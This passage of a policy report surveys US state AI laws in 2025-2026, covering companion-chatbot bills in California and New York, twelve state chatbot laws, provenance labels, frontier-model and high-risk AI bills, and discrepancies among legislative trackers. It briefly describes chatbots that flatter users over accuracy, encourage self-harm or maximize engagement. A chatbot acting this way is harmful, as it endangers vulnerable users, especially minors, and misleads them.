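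- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in sexually explicit interactions
- putting agreement with the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- maximizing engagement at the expense of the other safeguards

SB 243 allows a company with a sound protocol to comply even if its chatbot sometimes fails, whereas AB 1064 would have required the company to show that such a failure was not foreseeable. Few companies could have shown this, because chatbots compose a new answer each time and had already produced most of the listed behaviors.

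The opponents, led by CCIA, gave the example of weight-loss advice, which is harmless to most people but could encourage a user who has an eating disorder without the company knowing. In its letter asking for a veto, CCIA (2025) also objected to vague definitions and to the rules on when a company counts as knowing a user's age. Those rules would have tightened in 2027, when companies would have had to treat every user as a child unless they had reasonably determined otherwise. They would therefore have needed some form of age check for adults too.

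Other objections were weaker. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports critics' claim that the bill required factually accurate answers and would have made companies and regulators the judges of truth. The bill was narrower than that and dealt with chatbots that favor agreement over accuracy, although a regulator would still have needed some idea of what was accurate.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, the day he signed SB 243. He wrote that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI, and that teenagers need to learn to use such tools safely. The industry had made similar arguments, and Newsday mentions its warnings about losing AI tutors and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia.

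Newsom had some basis for the worry, since the definition could include general-purpose chatbots, according to the legislature's analysis. But AB 1064 covered only chatbots that remembered the user, asked unprompted emotional questions and sustained personal conversations. A company could have complied without a ban by offering teenagers a version without those features. Newsom did not address this option in his message.

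Bauer-Kahan accused Newsom of siding with "Big Tech", and Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, promised to try again. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills and hoped both would become law.

### New York's S5668

State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S5668 in February 2025. The bill covered ordinary business chatbots as well as companion chatbots. It would have barred a company that used a chatbot in place of a human representative from disclaiming responsibility for misleading information that cost a customer money, unless the company corrected the information and repaired the harm within 30 days of hearing about it. The company could not have disclaimed liability for bodily harm even if it met those conditions.

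The rules for companion chatbots were stricter. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required companies to detect thoughts of self-harm, display a way to reach a crisis organization, and lock the user out for at least 24 hours. For minors, the lockout would have lasted three days. Companies would also have had to estimate users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before serving a minor. A company that failed to do this would have been strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, if its chatbot contributed to a minor's self-harm. A lockout stops a harmful conversation, but it also cuts off someone in distress who may have no one else to talk to, and the bill would have left them with only a crisis contact.

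S5668 was ready for a Senate vote in March and went to the Rules Committee on June 13, according to Open States' *S 5668* (2025). A week later, the Transparency Coalition listed it among the bills that had run out of time. The entry says the bill would have barred chatbots from engaging with minors without parental consent, but that rule applied only to companion chatbots. It also omits that the state budget had adopted provisions from S5668 and another of Gonzalez's bills in May, as her office announced in New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025). The resulting companion chatbot law requires notices and a crisis protocol but leaves out the provisions on liability, parental consent and lockouts.

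### Twelve states by September 2026

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The list omits two of the coalition's four laws, Maine's and Utah's. Utah's law appears instead among at least eight state laws specifically on mental health chatbots.

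All twelve laws require a disclosure and a crisis protocol. All but New York's and Rhode Island's also give minors extra protection, which generally includes blocking sexual content, limiting rewards and other techniques that prolong use, preventing emotional dependence, and providing parental controls. Of these protections, SB 243 has a clause only for blocking sexual content.

NPR reports that the 2026 bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington were largely modeled on California's SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to the industry. As the Tech Oversight Project had predicted, other states copied the law, though several added to it. Washington's HB 2225 requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while California requires only a notice to known minors and people who might be misled.

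Colorado, Georgia and Oregon strengthened the crisis protocol by requiring companies to do more when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon's law ties the response to clinical best practice. A pending lawsuit suggests why this could matter. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025, is suing Google over his relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google says Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline, which is the only response that the California and New York laws spell out. A single case can't show how often referrals work, and the reports due in California from 2027 will include the number of referrals but not what happened afterwards.

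Connecticut revived the central idea of AB 1064. Its law prohibits companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues describe the law's list of harmful interactions as broader than other states'. Once the law takes effect, companies will have to redesign their chatbots for Connecticut teenagers or exclude those users, which would test Newsom's prediction.

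Companies now have to follow different rules in different states. They can manage most of the differences by showing every user the strictest notice, but the age requirements are harder. Most of the laws apply their rules for minors when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives companies an incentive not to find out. Colorado and Georgia require reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia ties the estimate to the risk of sexual content. To identify children this way, companies must also gather information about adults.

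The largest dispute is over which products the laws cover. NPR found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. The coalition also supplied text through its model chatbot bill. Exempting general-purpose assistants would address the industry's complaint about vague definitions, but it could also exclude ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case.

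New York's legislature passed another bill in 2026, over opposition from technology and business groups. It would prohibit chatbot companies from providing "unsafe features" to minors and let the attorney general bring cases on behalf of harmed users, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. In California, Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on a new children's bill that built on SB 243. In September 2026 he signed child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

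## The 2025 totals, the other bills and how other trackers compare

Chatbot laws were a small part of the coalition's 2025 count. Its annual review, the *2025 State AI Legislation Report*, lists 73 new AI laws in 27 states. Other trackers counted between 20 and 144, mainly because they disagree about which laws to include.

### The themes of the annual review

In its release for the review, the Transparency Coalition groups the laws by theme and counts how many states passed each kind. Fifteen states passed laws on deepfakes used for fraud, intellectual property theft or harassment. Eight passed laws meant to keep human professionals in charge of health care, five passed safeguards for children who use AI products, and four passed chatbot laws. The coalition also highlights some unusual laws. Illinois now requires human instructors in community colleges, Kansas and Oregon banned foreign AI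 systems such as China's DeepSeek from state computers, and Arkansas made users the owners of what AI generates from their prompts.

The health care figure is consistent with MultiState's November 2025 list of new laws that impose duties on private companies, which includes health care laws from nine states. Some of these laws restrict how insurers use AI to refuse claims, which isn't quite what the coalition's release describes. MultiState also lists a New Hampshire law that makes chat services liable for knowingly encouraging a child to self-harm. The coalition doesn't include New Hampshire in its chatbot theme, though it may have counted the law among those protecting children.

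### Why the totals differ

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives the largest totals, 1,208 bills and 144 laws. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies privacy and technology law, gives some of the smallest. The Brookings Institution, a research organization, covered only the first half of the year, according to PYMNTS's *States Have Introduced 260 AI-Related Bills So Far This Year* (2025). An official of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staff, gave round figures at a conference that fall.

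| Tracker | Counted up to | Bills | Laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Coalition | Late October 2025 | Nearly 600 | 73 | About 12% |
| MultiState | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Gluck and colleagues | September 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| NCSL, quoted by PYMNTS | Fall 2025 | About 1,000 | About 100 | About 10% |
| Brookings, quoted by PYMNTS | June 2025 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% |

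Different cutoff dates explain little of the gap between the coalition's count and MultiState's. MultiState's count rose only from 136 laws on November 21 to 144 at the end of the year. Newsom had already acted on California's bills by late October, when the coalition stopped counting.

The rules for which laws to count matter much more. MultiState counts laws on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and money for AI education. Of its 144 laws, 27 impose no duties on anyone and 22 apply only to public bodies. Without those, 95 laws remain, compared with the coalition's 73. Deepfake laws probably account for some of the remaining difference, since MultiState counts 67 of them, nearly as many as the coalition's whole list. The coalition's release gives no rule for what it included, so the published figures aren't enough to reconcile the two totals.

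Gluck and colleagues looked for bills likely to affect companies. They left out bills on elections, housing and public education, as well as changes to criminal law, which excluded many deepfake bills. They also counted bills as "enacted" if they had passed both chambers and were awaiting a governor's decision. According to their supplement, governors had signed only 11 of the 20 bills counted as enacted. Newsom later vetoed at least two of the other nine, SB 11 and AB 1064.

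Their 9.5% is also too low, because the 210 bills include proposals dealing only with government use of AI, while the 20 laws exclude them. About 160 of the bills placed obligations on industry. Removing the two vetoed bills from the 20 leaves 18 laws, or about 11% of those 160, which is close to the share in the coalition's and MultiState's figures.

The coalition's success rate of about one bill in eight is therefore more reliable than its total of 73. By MultiState's count, states enacted 99 of 634 bills in 2024, or 16%. The number of laws rose by 45% in 2025, but a smaller share of bills passed.

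A smaller disagreement is over how many AI bills Newsom signed in California in September 2024. A Pluribus News article quoted by the Transparency Coalition (2024) counted 17, while other accounts give 18. A difference of one is unsurprising because many bills mention AI alongside other subjects.

### Labels for real and AI-made content

One of those 2024 laws was SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act. According to the California Legislature, it requires developers of generative AI systems with more than a million users to embed a hidden marker, or "latent disclosure", in the content the systems produce. Jaisimha testified for the bill.

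AB 853, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, expanded the *California AI Transparency Act* in 2025 and delayed its start to August 2, 2026. Starting in 2027, the amended act requires large online platforms to check content for provenance data, which shows where an image or recording came from and whether AI made or changed it. In February 2026, a legislator introduced another bill to amend the act.

The coalition's release misstates AB 853's rule on cameras. It says California will require "all smartphones and cameras" to embed provenance watermarks by 2028. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3*, covers only devices first produced for sale in the state on or after January 1, 2028, and only as far as technically feasible. Manufacturers must give users the option to include a latent disclosure with the maker's name, the device and the time, and must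 embed latent disclosures by default, so presumably the feature will be on until a user turns it off.

The release is right that devices must embed a marker but wrong that all of them must do so by 2028. The coalition's June 2025 updates had described only the other half of the final rule, the user's option. Many genuine photographs will carry no marker after 2028, and anyone relying on the release might mistake them for fakes.

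New York's legislature considered similar rules in 2025. Alex Bores's A6540, the Stop Deepfakes Act, would have required provenance data on AI-made media and barred social media platforms from removing it. In April the Transparency Coalition called the bill one of its top priorities in the state. In June the coalition listed Andrew Gounardes's Senate provenance bill, S6954, among those that had run out of time. A provenance bill advanced out of committee in New York early in 2026, according to *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), a series on pending bills by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

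### Liability and the largest models

California's AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggie Krell, became law in 2025. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The coalition supported the bill and summarized this defense as "the machine acted on its own". Its account of the law is accurate. The law doesn't make companies automatically liable, so an injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

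State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to take safety measures, undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. It passed both chambers in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The Transparency Coalition described Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as "a more measured approach". In its June 2025 updates, the coalition mentioned the veto without saying whether it considered this a loss.

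The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed SB 1047's defeat and, later, the delay of AB 412, the copyright bill for which Jaisimha had testified. Both the foundation and the Transparency Coalition say they defend the public against powerful technology companies, but the foundation also worries about rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A list of bills that "didn't make it" therefore doesn't show whether the public lost anything when they failed.

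SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send summaries of some catastrophic risk assessments to the state. New York's RAISE Act, by Bores and Gounardes, aims to prevent "critical harm", which the Transparency Coalition explained as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. When the coalition included the act in its April roundup of bills it was supporting or following, the bill required an annual outside audit. Gluck and colleagues found no such requirement in the version that passed.

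Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that narrowed the definition of a large developer by adding a $500 million revenue threshold, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois had also enacted a frontier law by October 2026.

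### Broad rules for high-risk AI

The coalition had less success with broad bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 AI Act. That law covers "high-risk" systems, which make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. It is meant mainly to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which such a system treats people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait.

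Virginia's HB 2094 came closest to becoming law. It would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess a system's effects and let people appeal decisions. The House of Delegates approved it 51–47, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. The Transparency Coalition had listed the bill among those it backed.

New Mexico's HB 60, by Representative Christine Chandler, would have imposed similar duties and also let private individuals enforce them. The coalition called it a stronger version of Colorado's law, and Steve Wimmer testified before a committee that approved it 5–1. HB 60 stalled in the House in early March and never got a floor vote, and the coalition's April update doesn't explain why.

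Connecticut's SB 2 began as a broad high-risk bill, but the Senate passed a much weaker version focused on transparency. As the coalition reported, "the clock ran out" before the House voted. Governor Ned Lamont had also raised the possibility of a veto, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026). That gave House leaders less reason to make time for a vote. In April 2026 the Senate passed a successor, SB 5, 32–4, with Lamont's qualified support. Connecticut had enacted new AI legislation by June, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*.

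The coalition backed the original Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), which included rules against algorithmic discrimination. In March 2025 Representative Giovanni Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which applies many of its duties only to government. The House passed the new version 146–3. It still prohibits using AI to discriminate unlawfully, but evidence that a system disadvantages one group isn't enough to prove intent. It also creates a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under state supervision.

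The Transparency Coalition reported TRAIGA's signing on June 23 as the first time a Republican-led state had adopted a comprehensive AI law. It had told readers about the rewrite in the spring, but "comprehensive" overstates the law's scope. Gluck and colleagues classify TRAIGA under liability and sandboxes, and they found that no state passed a law as broad as Colorado's in 2025. TRAIGA took effect in January 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). Colorado's law had not taken effect by July 2026, when AI Law Tracker listed its effective date as January 1, 2027.

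### Did technology lobbying defeat the bills?

The coalition blamed lobbying most directly for Virginia's veto and for the failure of Washington's HB 1168. Other accounts partly support this explanation. Gluck and colleagues write that industry and free-market advocates opposed broad AI laws, warning that they would stifle innovation and make American companies less competitive. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* also gives industry pushback as one reason so few bills passed.

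These accounts show that companies resisted the bills, but they don't show that lobbying decided the result. In Virginia, nearly half the delegates who voted were already against HB 2094. Youngkin also signed another AI bill, which the coalition mentions in its own headline, and this weakens its claim that the lobbyists wanted to prevent any safeguards.

Most high-risk bills also failed too early for the cause to be visible. Gluck and colleagues tracked roughly 25, and 19 of them never moved past introduction. Lobbyists may have persuaded committee leaders not to schedule them, or the leaders may have had other priorities. For New Mexico and Connecticut, the coalition itself didn't mention lobbying.

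A bill's content also seems to matter. Republicans sponsored about a quarter of the bills Gluck and colleagues tracked but about 41% of those they counted as enacted. Republican bills more often dealt with government use of AI or protected companies from liability, so businesses had less reason to oppose them. That pattern is consistent with industry influence, but it could equally mean that many legislators agreed with businesses about regulation before anyone lobbied them.

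### Errors in the weekly updates

The coalition was misnumbering Wicks's bill as "AB 53" by June 6, three weeks before it corrected the error, probably because Wiener's SB 53 comes next on the same list. A reader who searched for AB 53 would have found an unrelated bill, but the author's name and the description were right, so readers could easily work around the mistake.

The June 6 update contains a more serious error. It said SB 11, SB 243 and SB 833 would not need to go through any Assembly committees, but on June 9 the Assembly sent all three to committees, as the coalition reported later that month. Readers who relied on the June 6 update would have thought the bills were close to a final vote and might have missed the hearings, where opponents could still ask for changes.

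Other trackers make mistakes too. MultiState's November analysis lists 136 of 1,136 bills as 10%, but the correct figure is 12%. Gluck and colleagues mark SB 11 and AB 1064 as enacted in their main text, and only the supplement makes clear that both were awaiting Newsom's decision. The coalition's updates are good for finding a bill and learning roughly what it would do, but the legislature's own page is a safer source for its number, status or exact requirements.

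### How others used the 2026 tallies

In April 2026 Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today* (2026) credited the coalition with a count of more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. The trade blog warned that the coalition is an advocacy group with an interest in the volume of legislation, but put the figure in its headline. It also noted that the coalition was the only source for the blog's reports on bills in Kansas and Nebraska. That month AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) cited a single coalition update ten times. Through such citations, errors like those of June 2025 can reach readers who never visit the coalition's site.

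The coalition's 2026 figure is not comparable with its 2025 total. If it had counted the same way in both years, the number of bills would have risen from nearly 600 in ten months to more than 1,500 in about three, so a broader count is more likely. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) reports 1,561 bills in 45 states through March. It names no source, but its figures for earlier years, about 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, match MultiState's. The coalition may have taken its 2026 number from the same source. The increase would be 29% over MultiState's 1,208 bills for 2025, with most of the year still to come.

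Changes in method also affect other trackers' counts. In Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI State Regulatory Frontiers* (2026), recorded that spring, a lawyer at the firm put its count at about 500 bills. The firm had stopped tracking election deepfakes and AI-made sexual images of children that year to focus on bills that matter to companies.
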